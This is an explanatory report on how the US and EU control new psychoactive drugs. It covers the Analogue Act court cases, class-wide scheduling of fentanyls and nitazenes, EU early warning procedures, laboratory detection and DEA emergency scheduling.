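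Chief Justice Roberts disagreed with the majority on one point. He thought that knowing which listed drug one is selling should not be enough by itself, because a seller may not know that an obscure drug is listed. He gave the example of two cough suppressants, dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, of which only hydrocodone was a controlled substance. His objection seems stronger for analogues, because sellers can't look them up in the schedules as they can listed drugs.

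McFadden also argued that the Act would be unconstitutionally vague unless the court adopted his stricter knowledge requirement. The court replied that judges can use that argument only to choose between plausible readings of an ambiguous law, and this law was unambiguous. It added that even if the law were ambiguous, requiring knowledge already makes a law less vague by narrowing its scope and limiting prosecutors' discretion. The court also said that if the similarity test was itself indeterminate, McFadden's proposal would not fix it. This last reply is correct, but it does not explain how to apply the test.

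Five months later a federal appeals court in Denver overturned the convictions of Iqbal Makkar and Gaurav Sehgal, who ran a small-town convenience store in Oklahoma. When state police asked about the incense on their shelves, the men offered to have it tested and to stop selling it until the results came back. Federal prosecutors charged them anyway, and persuaded the trial judge to exclude evidence of the offer. As far as the appeals court could tell, the prosecution had no evidence that either man knew anything about the incense's chemical structure. It relied instead on a jury instruction that let jurors infer this knowledge from the fact that the men knew the incense had effects like marijuana's.

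Gorsuch, who now sits on the Supreme Court, wrote the opinion in *United States v. Makkar* (2015). He called it a logical fallacy to infer that drugs with similar effects have similar structures, since their structures often differ. Tylenol and aspirin both relieve pain, for instance, but most scientists put them in different chemical groups. Government chemists had said in an earlier case that the inference was "not scientifically sound". He also held that the jury should have heard about the offer to test the incense, because people who already know what a product contains have little reason to ask for a test.

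Gorsuch doubted whether the Act could survive, though the case did not require him to decide. He wrote that it was an open question what "substantially similar" means for either structure or effect. Earlier that year, the Supreme Court had struck down a sentencing law that extended a list of violent crimes to other, unspecified ones. He thought the Analogue Act might lead judges into the same "analytical swamp", one drug at a time. The Act has survived so far, and Prelogar and colleagues cite decisions from seven other appeals courts rejecting vagueness challenges. One of them, a 1996 ruling available on Justia, rejected a challenge that relied on *Forbes*.

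Together, *McFadden* and *Makkar* protect shopkeepers who openly sell a product without knowing its chemistry. They give less protection to a manufacturer such as Galecki, who had told a supplier that the fluorine in XLR-11 made it stronger and its high longer. Someone who had never studied the molecule would be unlikely to know that.

### The Act as a backstop

The Act let prosecutors charge sales of XLR-11 made before the drug was listed, but the case took years. Zencense was selling XLR-11 by July 2012, when agents raided its warehouse in Nevada. The DEA listed the drug in May 2013, and that listing could not have applied to earlier sales. The Ninth Circuit did not rule on the convictions until December 2023, more than ten years after the listing.

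A conviction doesn't settle whether a drug is an analogue for the next defendant. In a separate prosecution, another jury had to compare the same two molecules. The Ninth Circuit (2020) describes that case, using XLR-11's other name, 5-F-UR-144. The defence lawyers in *Galecki* complain that the government publishes no list of the drugs it considers analogues. A published list would give sellers fairer warning, but it would also let them see which variants prosecutors had not yet noticed.

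Prosecutors can sometimes prove a drug's effect more easily than its structure. The Ninth Circuit (2015) allowed drug users to testify about how alleged analogues compared with cocaine and methamphetamine, provided the prosecution connected those two drugs to the listed drugs in the case.

Many defendants plead guilty, so the prosecution never has to prove its case. In the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Novak* (2016), two Wisconsin shop owners pleaded guilty to charges involving XLR-11 and similar drugs after undercover officers had made 28 purchases. Published appeals are a poor guide to how often prosecutors use the Act, because they leave out cases that prosecutors decline and most cases that end in a plea. The Justice Department's complaint about the burden of analogue cases suggests that it prefers to have a drug listed when it can.

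The Act did not stop the spice trade from moving from one unlisted drug to the next. Felman and colleagues, citing the government's expert, say that manufacturers replaced JWH-018 with AM-2201 just before JWH-018 was listed, and that XLR-11 became common as AM-2201 was about to be listed. Sellers were behaving as though only the scheduled drugs were illegal, despite the Analogue Act. But McFadden's labels suggest that some sellers took the Act seriously enough to try to get round it. It may also have deterred others, who would not appear in court records.

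Listing a drug also extends the Act's reach, because prosecutors can then compare newer drugs with it. AET, the drug in *Forbes*, was in Schedule I by the time of *United States v. Klecker* (E.D. Va. 2002), where prosecutors treated a related drug as its analogue. Similarly, prosecutors treated MDPV as an analogue in *McFadden*, but it was a listed drug by the time of *United States v. Lawton* (FindLaw), where they compared another stimulant, alpha-PVP, with it. The Act therefore works better when officials keep the schedules current.

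Critics have proposed replacing the Analogue Act. Brisson (2020), in *Ending the Creation of “Legal” Synthetic Drugs*, argues that the Act leaves police lagging behind the chemists and makes jurors settle difficult questions of chemistry by choosing between experts. A House committee report (U.S. Congress, 2018) backed a bill to create a new "schedule A" for synthetic drugs, with a faster way to list them. The bill would also have settled the argument over "or" by requiring a similar structure in every case, though it left "substantially similar" undefined. The Congressional Budget Office expected the bill to allow some prosecutions that were otherwise impossible, but against relatively few people. The current U.S. Code still has the 1986 wording. For fentanyls, Congress instead controlled the whole chemical class, so prosecutors no longer have to show a jury that each new variant is similar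 to a listed drug.

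## Controlling a whole chemical class: fentanyls and nitazenes

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid, 50 to 100 times as potent as morphine, that doctors use for severe pain. It is in Schedule II, the strictest class for drugs with an accepted medical use. In the 2010s, chemists abroad began making close chemical variants of fentanyl that were not listed in any schedule, and traffickers smuggled them into the United States. From 2015 the DEA issued eight emergency orders covering seventeen of these drugs, but the agency wrote that manufacturers altered the molecule again each time (DEA, 2018).

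Figures in *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, suggest how far the DEA lagged behind new fentanyls. The DEA identified 26 new fentanyl relatives between January 2016 and January 2018, about one a month, and an emergency order typically took over a year. If each drug had stayed on the market until officials listed it, the formula N = L / T implies that more than a dozen unlisted fentanyls would have been on sale at any time, though many probably disappeared sooner.

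On 6 February 2018 the DEA used its emergency power to put the whole class in Schedule I, including molecules nobody had yet made. This cut the listing lag to zero for any new variant in the class.

### The five permitted changes

A fentanyl-related substance is one that differs from fentanyl by one or more of five kinds of change and has no entry of its own in the schedules. The DEA modelled this definition on a British generic entry from 1986.

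A fentanyl molecule is built around piperidine, a ring of five carbon atoms and one nitrogen. That nitrogen is attached to a two-carbon chain ending in a benzene ring. A second nitrogen, attached to the opposite side of the piperidine ring, carries another benzene ring and a three-carbon group called propionyl.

| Part of fentanyl | Permitted change | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benzene ring at the end of the chain | Replace it with any other single ring | A five-sided ring containing sulphur |
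| The chain and its benzene ring | Attach any of several kinds of small group | Beta-methyl fentanyl, with one extra carbon on the chain |
| Central ring | Attach any of a similar set of groups | One extra carbon on the ring |
| Benzene ring on the second nitrogen | Replace it with any single aromatic ring (a stable type that includes benzene), with or without attachments | Para-methylfentanyl, with one extra carbon on the ring |
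| Propionyl group | Replace it with another acyl group (one that also attaches through a carbon double-bonded to oxygen) | Phenyl fentanyl, where the new group contains a benzene ring |

The DEA (2021) has identified the three drugs in the table as members of the class. A single molecule can combine several changes. For example, the structure of ortho-methyl methoxyacetylfentanyl in the Federal Register has an extra carbon on the second benzene ring and a different acyl group in place of propionyl, but is otherwise the same as fentanyl.

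The definition sets no limit on the size of the acyl group or on what chemists can attach to a replacement ring, so nobody can say exactly how many substances the class covers. GAO says the number could be in the thousands.

The five changes do not include shortening the two-carbon chain, which produces benzylfentanyl. The DEA listed benzylfentanyl in 1985 because its structure was similar to fentanyl's, and delisted it a year later after finding no evidence that people would abuse it.

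### From emergency order to permanent law

The 2018 order was temporary. To make it permanent, the DEA needed an eight-factor evaluation from HHS, which it requested in February 2020. HHS officials doubted they could evaluate so many molecules, some of which did not exist, and had not finished by March 2021.

Congress can list drugs without such an evaluation, but at first it only extended the order. It did so ten times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* (2025), and the last extension was due to expire on 30 September 2025. On 16 July 2025, the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025), or HALT Fentanyl Act, made the class control permanent. The act lists the same five changes in almost the same words.

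The Act allows the Attorney General to publish a list of substances that fit the definition, but the list is only a guide. A substance that fits the definition is controlled even if it is unlisted, because its absence from the list "does not negate the control status of the substance".

The DEA had already worked this way under the temporary order. In April 2019, *Chemical names of previously controlled fentanyl related substances* (2019) named five drugs and stated that they had been in Schedule I since February 2018. Someone could have sold one of them for fourteen months before the DEA published its name under the order.

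The class definition gives sellers less warning than a named entry but more than the Analogue Act does. A chemist can compare a molecule with the five changes and get a definite answer. A street dealer usually doesn't know the structure of what he sells, so the definition gives him little practical notice. The knowledge requirement in *McFadden* still protects him.

The DEA has continued to list individual fentanyls. In September 2025 it permanently listed seven, as the drug-policy magazine Filter reported in *DEA Bans More Fentanyl Analogs, Months After Class-Wide Scheduling*. The HALT Act's class excludes any fentanyl that the DEA has listed individually, and these seven were under a separate temporary listing that would have expired at the end of the year.

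### Fewer new fentanyls

GAO compared laboratory reports of drugs that police and customs officers obtained in the two years before the order and the two years after. Reports of fentanyl analogues that were not individually listed fell 89%, from 7,058 in 2016 and 2017 to 787 in 2018 and 2019.

Much of that drop came from a change in what the figure included. Shortly before the class order, the DEA had listed 11 analogues by name, which removed them from the later count. Laboratories reported those 11 drugs 5,065 times in 2018 and 2019. Adding them back gives 5,852 reports and reduces the drop to about 17%. Reports of all fentanyl analogues and related compounds, whether individually listed or not, rose from 28,464 to 43,967.

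The number of newly identified analogues is better evidence, because listing a drug by name doesn't change that number. The DEA found 26 in the 25 months before the order and 12 in the 30 months after, so the rate fell by more than half. The later ones were also rare. Laboratories reported one earlier analogue, acryl fentanyl, 2,149 times in 2016 and 2017, more than four times the total for all 12 later ones.

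DEA officials told GAO that the class control was the main reason for the fall in new analogues. GAO declined to assign a cause. It had only two years of data from after the order, and prices, detection methods, police priorities and China's own controls could all have affected the figures.

Ordinary fentanyl was also becoming more common. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that deaths involving fentanyl rose in 2018 while deaths involving its analogues fell. A trafficker with a cheap supply of fentanyl has less reason to pay a chemist for a substitute, whether or not the substitute is controlled. The order probably discouraged new variants, since it removed their main legal advantage, but these figures can't show by how much. They also can't support the suggestion by Justice Department officials that the order reduced deaths, because nobody keeps a national count of deaths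 from fentanyl-related substances.

Prosecutors rarely used the order, bringing eight cases under it by December 2020. The Congressional Research Service collected figures by fiscal year (October to September) on people sentenced in federal courts for trafficking.

| Drug | 2019 | 2020 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fentanyl | 895 | 1,023 | 3,639 |
| Fentanyl analogues | 126 | 122 | 348 |
| Analogues covered only by the class order | 2 | 1 | Not available |

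Few prosecutions under a ban can mean either that it deters people or that prosecutors don't need it. In at least 143 of the 194 fentanyl analogue cases that federal prosecutors recorded for 2019, the charges included another Schedule I drug. Many of these defendants would have faced serious charges even without the class order. After 2020 the published figures don't separate drugs under the class order from individually listed analogues, so they can't show whether prosecutors began to use the order more.

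### China's class control

China was a major source of finished fentanyls, and US officials had pressed it to control the whole class. It did so on 1 May 2019. US officials told GAO that the Chinese definition is slightly broader than the American one and includes some precursors, the chemicals used to make fentanyl.

| Seizures of fentanyl and its analogues at US ports of entry | Fiscal year 2018 | Fiscal year 2020, first ten months |
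| --- | --- | --- |
| From China | 352 | 10 |
| From Mexico | 220 | 669 |

Direct shipments from China had nearly ceased. Even the count of 10 seizures is too high, because four were inactive substances and three dated from 2017.

But most of the fall came before the Chinese law. Customs officers made 76 seizures from China in December 2017 and only three in May 2018, a year before the law took effect. Chinese manufacturers may have stopped early because their government warned them, though US officials couldn't say when the warnings went out. The DEA had also announced its own class order in December 2017, and US customs was getting better at finding fentanyl in the post.

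The timing of the fall fits the American order better than the Chinese law. Neither class control easily explains the whole fall, though, because customs records combine fentanyl with its analogues, and both countries had already listed fentanyl itself. The class controls should therefore have had little direct effect on trade in fentanyl.

Production moved to Mexico, where criminal groups increasingly made fentanyl from imported precursors. US officers seized 1,895 pounds of fentanyl at ports of entry in 2018 and 3,967 pounds in 2020. These weights overstate the growth in supply, because fentanyl from Mexico averaged less than 10% purity, while fentanyl mailed from China was usually over 90% pure.

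Chinese suppliers meanwhile turned to selling precursors, and then "pre-precursors", unlisted chemicals that a buyer can convert into listed precursors. After controlling the whole class of finished drugs, officials faced the same substitution problem one stage earlier in production.

### The case against listing untested molecules

The main objection to a class entry is that it restricts thousands of molecules nobody has tested. In its 2018 order, the DEA stated that substances with these changes, in any combination, had been found to act like fentanyl. That can't be literally true of molecules nobody has made, so the DEA was predicting their effects from their structure.

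Such predictions are often right. By March 2021, HHS had evaluated 15 members of the class and found that all were active opioids with a high potential for abuse. But the DEA had chosen those 15 from drugs that turned up in forensic laboratories, and traffickers prefer drugs that work, so the result is weak evidence about the members that nobody has tried to sell.

Small changes to the fentanyl molecule can greatly change its effect. Carfentanil has six more atoms than fentanyl and is about 100 times as potent, while benzylfentanyl, with one carbon fewer in its chain, has no opioid effect. GAO counted 31 individually listed analogues that would otherwise fall within the class, and five of them are in Schedule II because doctors use them as medicines. One of the five, the surgical painkiller remifentanil, would have started out in Schedule I if chemists had discovered it after 2018.

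A drug usually gets its own entry because doctors or traffickers already use it, so the share of medicines in the whole class is probably much lower than five in 31. Most untested members may never interest anyone. The researchers GAO interviewed worried that scientists might overlook exceptions, such as a better painkiller or a treatment for overdoses, because Schedule I makes these drugs harder to study.

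Civil rights groups worried more about defendants, because under the class entry prosecutors don't have to prove that a drug has any effect. Justice Department officials thought they were unlikely to prosecute anyone over an inactive substance, but they had no specific guidance against it. The groups knew of at least three people charged since 2018 with Schedule I offences over benzylfentanyl. Benzylfentanyl is outside the class, so the class definition didn't cause these charges, but they make the officials' reassurance less convincing.

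The penalties make such mistakes more serious. Trafficking 400 grams of a mixture containing fentanyl carries a ten-year minimum sentence, but the threshold is only 100 grams if the mixture contains a fentanyl analogue. The whole mixture counts toward the threshold, even if it contains only a trace of the drug. The HALT Act applies the lower threshold to the whole class, so a trafficker can receive a longer minimum sentence for a weak relative of fentanyl than for the same weight of fentanyl itself.

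Supporters of class-wide control argue that listing fentanyls one at a time cannot keep up with new variants. Federal public defenders counter that the Analogue Act already makes the harmful ones illegal. But some prosecutors told GAO that they avoid using the Act where they can. In one set of three cases, none involving fentanyls, a substance counted as an analogue in two but not in the third.

HHS officials favoured adding a test of effect to the definition, so that a molecule would have to act like an opioid as well as resemble fentanyl in structure. Congress had done something similar for synthetic cannabinoids in 2012. The DEA objected that nobody would know whether a new molecule was illegal until someone had tested it. Requiring tests would bring back part of the delay and uncertainty that the class entry removed. *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances*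 (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes a more radical bill from 2019, which would have put opioids in Schedule I according to the receptor they activate, whatever their structure.

The backlog before 2018 makes speed a persuasive reason to control the whole class. But the need for speed doesn't justify the heavier penalties, or keeping substances in Schedule I after testing shows they are harmless. In 2019, a federal working group recommended that Congress combine class control with easier research and a faster way to remove substances from the schedule. The HALT Act simplified some research rules but didn't include faster removal.

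### Nitazenes

Nitazenes are also opioids, and some are more potent than fentanyl. Chemists first made them in the 1950s, and some sellers now use them in place of fentanyls. The fentanyl definition doesn't apply to them because they have a different core, a benzene ring fused to a five-sided ring containing two nitrogens.

The UK brought in a generic entry for nitazenes in January 2025, and China controlled them as a class that July.

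In the United States, the DEA has listed several nitazenes individually, and members of Congress have proposed controlling the whole class. *H.R. 7970* (2026), introduced in March 2026, would put nitazenes permanently in Schedule I. A House committee approved it on 21 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Three Latta measures pass Energy and Commerce Committee* (2026). In a statement from Eugene Vindman's office, one of the bill's sponsors called nitazenes "the next fentanyl". If the bill doesn't become law before this Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

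The *Nitazene Control Act* (2025), a Senate bill, shows how a class definition can be ambiguous. It defines the class with a list of three items: a structural description, any substance that activates the mu-opioid receptor (the main target of morphine and fentanyl), and eleven named drugs. It doesn't specify how the three combine. If meeting any one is enough, the bill could put loperamide, an ordinary diarrhoea medicine that activates the same receptor, in Schedule I unless officials exempted it. If a drug has to meet all three, the bill covers only the eleven it names. The bill is probably meant to cover the named drugs plus any others that have both the structure and the effect, but the text would need to state that.

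## Early warning systems for new drugs

Officials could not write a class entry for nitazenes until somebody noticed that people were selling them. The European Union has had an early warning system for new drugs since 1997. In each member state, a national office called a focal point gathers reports from police, customs and laboratories. It passes them to the European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA) in Lisbon, which was called the European Monitoring Centre for Drugs and Drug Addiction (EMCDDA) until July 2024. The agency alerts the other countries and, if a drug looks dangerous enough, starts a procedure that can end in an EU-wide ban.

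### How isotonitazene reached the EU's list

The EMCDDA first heard of isotonitazene, a nitazene, through a Belgian test purchase. According to the agency's *Isotonitazene*, the Belgian focal point bought some for $400 a gram through a private Telegram group, from a vendor who advertised it as a related opioid already under UN control. The sample arrived on 1 July 2019, and the agency formally notified the other countries on 26 August. Estonian police had seized some in April, but this emerged only later.

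In February 2020, as more countries found isotonitazene, the agency issued a public health advisory and asked them to report new cases quickly. By late March, six countries had identified the drug. They had reported two deaths involving it, but had seized only about 110 grams of powder.

Meanwhile the agency was preparing an initial report, which the European Commission uses to decide whether a drug needs a full risk assessment. The agency sent a questionnaire to every focal point. It also asked the European Medicines Agency whether any medicine contained the drug, Europol whether criminal groups were involved, and the World Health Organization (WHO) whether the UN was already reviewing it.

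The agency's scientific committee assessed the risks of isotonitazene on 26 May 2020. According to EMCDDA records, the Commission decided on 2 September to add the drug to the EU's list, and member states had until 3 June 2021 to change their laws. They must make trafficking in a listed drug a crime, but EU law lets each country decide how to treat possession for personal use.

### What the 2017 reform changed

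Isotonitazene was the first drug to go through a risk assessment under rules that the EU adopted in 2017 and applied from November 2018. The Commission had warned in its *Assessment of the functioning of Council Decision 2005/387/JHA* (2011) that new drugs were appearing fast enough to strain the old procedure. The table compares the old and new rules. Its sources are EUR-Lex's *Information exchange, risk assessment and control of new psychoactive substances* for the old rules and the EMCDDA's *New legislation published today to bring faster response to new drugs* (2017) for the main changes.

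| Step | 2005 rules | Rules since November 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First report on the drug | The agency and Europol write it jointly | The agency writes it within five weeks of asking other EU agencies for information |
| Request for a risk assessment | The Council, made up of national ministers, decides | The Commission decides within two weeks |
| Risk assessment | A scientific committee, with a longer deadline | A scientific committee, within six weeks |
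| Decision to list | The Council decides; the Commission has six weeks to propose it | The Commission decides, unless Parliament or the Council objects within two months |
| National laws | Within 12 months | Within six months |

Before the reform, a drug stayed off the list until ministers agreed to add it. Now the Commission's decision to add a drug takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within two months. Either can extend that period by another two months.

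The current deadlines add up to about eleven months, but some steps have no fixed deadline. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1322* (2023), which kept this part of the system unchanged, sets no date by which the agency must begin an initial report. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Framework Decision 2004/757/JHA* (2004), as amended, the Commission need only make its listing decision "without undue delay". If it decides not to list a drug, it has six weeks to explain why.

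### Early detection and a late decision

The stimulant 2-MMC, a close relative of mephedrone, went through the same procedure five years later.

| Step | Isotonitazene | 2-MMC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earliest known presence on the EU market | April 2019 | 2013 |
| Formal notification | 26 August 2019 | 8 May 2014 |
| Intensive monitoring begins | 7 February 2020 | 10 July 2024 |
| Agency requests data for the initial report | 28 February 2020 | 28 February 2025 |
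| Risk assessment | 26 May 2020 | 20–21 May 2025 |
| Commission decides to list | 2 September 2020 | 14 October 2025 |
| Deadline for national laws | 3 June 2021 | 12 July 2026 |

The two drugs took about the same time to reach the final deadline after the agency asked for data, 15 months for isotonitazene and 16 and a half for 2-MMC. The Commission's open-ended step took about three of those months for isotonitazene and four and a half for 2-MMC. The DEA took more than four and a half years to list diphenidine after sending its data to HHS, so the EU's deadlines probably help.

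They did not change the nearly eleven years between the notification of 2-MMC and the request for data. But EUDA (2025) figures suggest that most of that wait was reasonable. Authorities recorded only 157 kilograms of 2-MMC powder from 2013 to 2017. China, then the main source, banned the drug in October 2015, and from 2018 to 2021 authorities recorded 39 grams. Listing 2-MMC in 2014 would have used the EU's effort on a drug that was about to disappear.

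The drug returned when European suppliers began importing it in bulk from India, mainly through the Netherlands, where it was legal. Authorities recorded 45.7 tonnes of imports between 2022 and 2024. The main delay was the roughly two years before the agency began intensive monitoring in July 2024. An automatic review of any old drug whose imports suddenly jump might have shortened that delay, but a faster risk assessment wouldn't have.

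Many countries did not need the warning to control 2-MMC. By 2025, 21 of the 27 EU member states already restricted it, nine through generic definitions of cathinones and three because it is an isomer of mephedrone. France had controlled it since August 2012, before anyone had found it in Europe. The EU listing mattered mainly for the other six, one of which, the Netherlands, had already planned a generic definition for July 2025.

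The EU can list a drug without proof that it has killed anyone. *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2025/2062* (2025) listed three cathinones, 2-MMC, NEP and 4-BMC. Countries had reported 63 deaths with confirmed exposure to NEP and eight with confirmed exposure to 2-MMC, but no deaths or confirmed poisonings for 4-BMC. The Commission acknowledged large gaps in the evidence and relied partly on the drugs' similarity to cathinones that the UN already controls.

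### The route to the UN conventions

UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office, collects reports of new drugs from around the world and circulates warnings. Its warning about isotonitazene drew partly on the EU agency's data.

These warnings don't put a drug under international control, which requires a vote by the 53 states on the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs. Before the vote, WHO's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence publishes a critical review of the drug and a written recommendation. Listing a drug under the 1971 convention, which covers most synthetic stimulants and hallucinogens, takes a two-thirds majority.

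Any drug that the UN lists automatically counts as a drug under EU law. To avoid repeating work, the EU normally does not assess a drug's risks itself once the WHO committee has published its review and recommendation, or if the UN has considered the drug and decided not to list it. The EU can still do so if it has enough evidence to justify an assessment.

The UN route reaches more countries, but most new drugs never go through it. WHO told the EU agency in March 2025 that the UN system had never assessed 2-MMC, which had by then been on sale in Europe for about twelve years.

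### What American laboratories can detect

EU law requires member states to report new drugs, but the United States has no national reporting standard for the state and local laboratories that test seized drugs. For GAO's *Street Drug Analysis* (2026), auditors spoke to officials at 15 of these laboratories and visited six federal ones.

These early warning systems all use gas chromatography-mass spectrometry (GC-MS). The instrument separates a mixture into its chemicals, turns each into charged particles and measures their masses. A chemist then compares the pattern with that of a reference standard. The method can't always distinguish molecules that differ only in where one atom sits, such as para-fluorofentanyl and ortho-fluorofentanyl. Newer mass spectrometers can screen a sample within minutes. Portable devices let police test drugs on the spot, but untrained users often get poor results.

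Nuclear magnetic resonance can reveal the structure of an unknown molecule, but it needs a fairly pure sample and expensive equipment, and most laboratories that have the equipment are federal. A county laboratory may therefore find an unfamiliar substance in a sample and have no way to identify it.

Even after someone has worked out a new drug's structure, manufacturers can take up to a few months to produce a reference standard. That is a long delay because, as GAO notes, a new drug trend can emerge in a year or less. Standards are also expensive, and some laboratories have to choose which ones to buy. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used to fund free kits of standards, but its contract expired in September 2024. One possible remedy is in the EU's 2023 regulation, under which the EU agency is expected to pay to develop standards for new drugs.

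Laboratories also lack staff, money and time. One county laboratory doesn't test samples from cases that the county won't prosecute. That must hide unlisted drugs in particular, because cases involving them often leave nothing to prosecute. In some places, scientists who detect an uncontrolled drug don't officially report it. Some laboratories therefore don't record the evidence that would help the DEA to list a drug, because the drug isn't already listed.

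Sharing better methods has been hard too. The DEA developed a standard GC-MS method that identifies more than 300 substances in 15 minutes. Of 21 laboratories that GAO asked about it, nine didn't know it existed, six didn't want it and only three were interested. GAO made no recommendations, because the problems mainly affect state and local laboratories. That seems an odd reason, given that the DEA depends on those laboratories' reports to track new drugs nationally.

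### What the warnings achieve

A warning can help laboratories and doctors before any ban takes effect. In 2020 the EU agency cautioned that many laboratories might not yet be screening for isotonitazene, so some seizures and deaths could have gone unnoticed. An alert gives laboratories a reason to start screening, but the extra detections can make a drug appear to spread faster than it does. This makes it hard to judge from reported cases whether an alert has reduced harm.

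Xylazine, a veterinary tranquilliser that dealers mix with fentanyl, shows that an alert may achieve little by itself. Naloxone, the usual treatment for an opioid overdose, doesn't reverse xylazine's effects. The Center for Forensic Science Research and Education, a non-profit laboratory, published an alert about xylazine in October 2020, according to GAO. Deaths involving the drug rose sharply between 2020 and 2021. The White House drug policy office declared the mixture an emerging threat in April 2023, two and a half years after the alert, and the government drew up a national response plan only after that declaration. Another tranquilliser, medetomidine, may now be replacing xylazine.

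Warnings are more useful when officials can act on them quickly. The DEA has used the same centre's data to support emergency scheduling orders.

### Are fewer new drugs appearing?

European countries reported 41 new drugs in 2010, 49 in 2011 and 73 in 2012, according to an EMCDDA and Europol report on drugsandalcohol.ie. They reported 66 in 2016 and, according to EUDA (2026), 50 in 2025. The agency now monitors 1,050 substances, up from about 930 at the end of 2022 (The Irish Times, *EU ‘deeply concerned’ by risks of potent new psychoactive drugs*, 2023). The total has grown by about 40 a year since then, compared with nearly 70 a year between 2013 and 2017.

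The slowdown could mean that chemists are launching fewer drugs or that laboratories are missing more of them. European laboratories certainly miss some. For example, not all of them can tell 2-MMC from its two closest isomers. But 13 countries identified 2-MMC for the first time between 2022 and 2025, so laboratories are still looking. This is only weak evidence that monitoring remains good, because laboratories already knew about 2-MMC and could buy a reference standard for it, which made it easier to recognise than a molecule nobody has reported before.

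A better check would be to measure how long each new drug had been on sale before the agency issued its notification. For isotonitazene, the gap was about four months. If monitoring had weakened, the gap should have grown over the years, and more drugs should have been widespread before anyone reported them. If the gap had stayed the same while the counts fell, a real decline would be more likely.

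Even a real decline in the number of new drugs wouldn't mean the market was shrinking. In 2024, authorities recorded more than 40 tonnes of 2-MMC, NEP and 4-BMC, though they may have counted some shipments twice, first as legal imports and then as seizures. None of the three added to that year's count of new drugs, because all had been on the European market since 2013 or earlier.

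## Emergency listing of drugs in the United States

Temporary scheduling, the DEA's emergency power, lets the agency put a drug in Schedule I about a month after it announces the plan. According to *FDA Announces Plan to Restrict 7-OH Opioid Products* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Venable, over the past 25 years the DEA has generally issued a temporary order before listing a drug in Schedule I permanently. Diphenidine and 4-FA were exceptions that went through only the ordinary procedure.

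The DEA used the power several times in 2026. In June it gave notice in the Federal Register that it would list O-desmethyltramadol, the main active substance the body makes from the painkiller tramadol. In August it listed the experimental opioid SR-17018 despite a legal challenge, which Students for Sensible Drug Policy describes in *DEA Ignores Legal Challenge, Moves Forward With Emergency Schedule I Placement* (2026). Its most contested orders concerned opioids related to kratom, a plant that millions of Americans use.

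### How the power works

The DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026), an order covering three of those opioids, sets out the steps that section 811(h) requires. The agency must find that listing the drug is "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety". The power is meant for drugs that are not in any other schedule and that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has neither approved nor cleared for clinical trials.

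To make that finding, the DEA considers three of the eight ordinary factors: the history and current pattern of abuse, the scope and significance of the abuse, and the risk to public health. It does not have to decide whether the drug has an accepted medical use. It must notify HHS and consider any comments, but it doesn't need HHS to evaluate the drug, and HHS cannot veto the listing, though it can in the ordinary procedure.

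The DEA must also publish a notice of intent, with its reasons, in the Federal Register. It can issue the order once 30 days have passed since both the publication and the notice to HHS. The order can take effect the same day and lasts two years. If the DEA starts proceedings to schedule the drug permanently in that time, it can extend the order by up to a year.

An emergency order can place a drug only in Schedule I, so it can control a new drug more strictly than established drugs that are chemically similar. For example, a new drug similar to Xanax would go into Schedule I with heroin, even though Xanax is in Schedule IV.

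The law bars courts from directly reviewing a temporary order. The DEA also says it need not invite public comments, because Congress told it to act by "order" and the comment requirement applies to rules. If a court disagreed, the agency would argue that urgency justifies skipping comments.

### The Toubys' challenge

Congress created the power in 1984 because underground chemists could sell a new drug legally while officials worked through the ordinary procedure. At that time an order lasted one year and could be extended by six months.

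Daniel and Lyrissa Touby faced charges of making 4-methylaminorex, a stimulant sold as "Euphoria", which the DEA had listed by temporary order. They argued that Congress could not let an official create crimes on such a vague standard. They also said that the Attorney General, who prosecutes drug offences, should not decide which drugs are illegal, and that he had no authority to delegate that decision to the DEA.

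The Supreme Court unanimously rejected all three arguments in *Touby v. United States* (1991). Congress may delegate power if it gives the official an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the court held that the imminent-hazard standard was one. The court thought the three factors and the notice requirements supplied enough detail even if criminal law required more detailed guidance. The Constitution separates powers between branches of government, so Congress could give both jobs to the same part of the executive.

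The court also read the bar on review narrowly, so someone charged with a crime can still argue in his defence that the temporary order was invalid. That defence had already worked in *United States v. Spain* (1987), where a federal appeals court overturned an MDMA conviction because the Attorney General had not yet formally given the emergency power to the DEA. But a shopkeeper who thinks an order is mistaken has to break it and risk prison before he can use that defence, and most will stop selling the product instead.

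According to the *Touby* opinion, ordinary scheduling typically took six to twelve months, so the original eighteen months left enough time to finish it. In 2012 Congress lengthened the period to two years, extendable by one. This makes a gap in control less likely but doubles how long a mistaken order can last before the DEA has to start permanent proceedings.

### One order from start to finish

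CUMYL-PEGACLONE is a synthetic cannabinoid that the UN voted to control in April 2021, at the same session as diphenidine. The DEA temporarily placed it in Schedule I on 12 December 2023, along with five other synthetic cannabinoids. According to the Federal Register, the agency extended the temporary order two years later, to 12 December 2026, and provided that a permanent rule would replace it. The DEA made the listing permanent in May 2026.

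The comparison with diphenidine suggests how much sooner a temporary order can make a drug illegal. The two drugs joined the permanent schedules within about four months of each other in 2026, but CUMYL-PEGACLONE had by then been in Schedule I for almost two and a half years. The permanent procedure was still slow, but the temporary order kept the drug illegal while the DEA completed it.

The expiry date may also have helped to get the permanent listing finished, because a drug that the DEA considered dangerous would have become legal again if the agency had missed it. An ordinary listing has no such deadline, and diphenidine's waited for three and a half years after HHS had replied. A deadline is not always enough, however, as Congress had to keep extending the 2018 fentanyl order.

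### The withdrawn kratom notice

People in Southeast Asia have long chewed the leaves of the kratom tree or made them into tea. The leaves contain mitragynine and, in much smaller amounts, 7-hydroxymitragynine (7-OH). Both activate the mu-opioid receptor, as morphine does. Low doses act as a stimulant and higher doses as a sedative. Some Americans use kratom to manage pain or to stay off stronger opioids, although the FDA has not approved it for any purpose.

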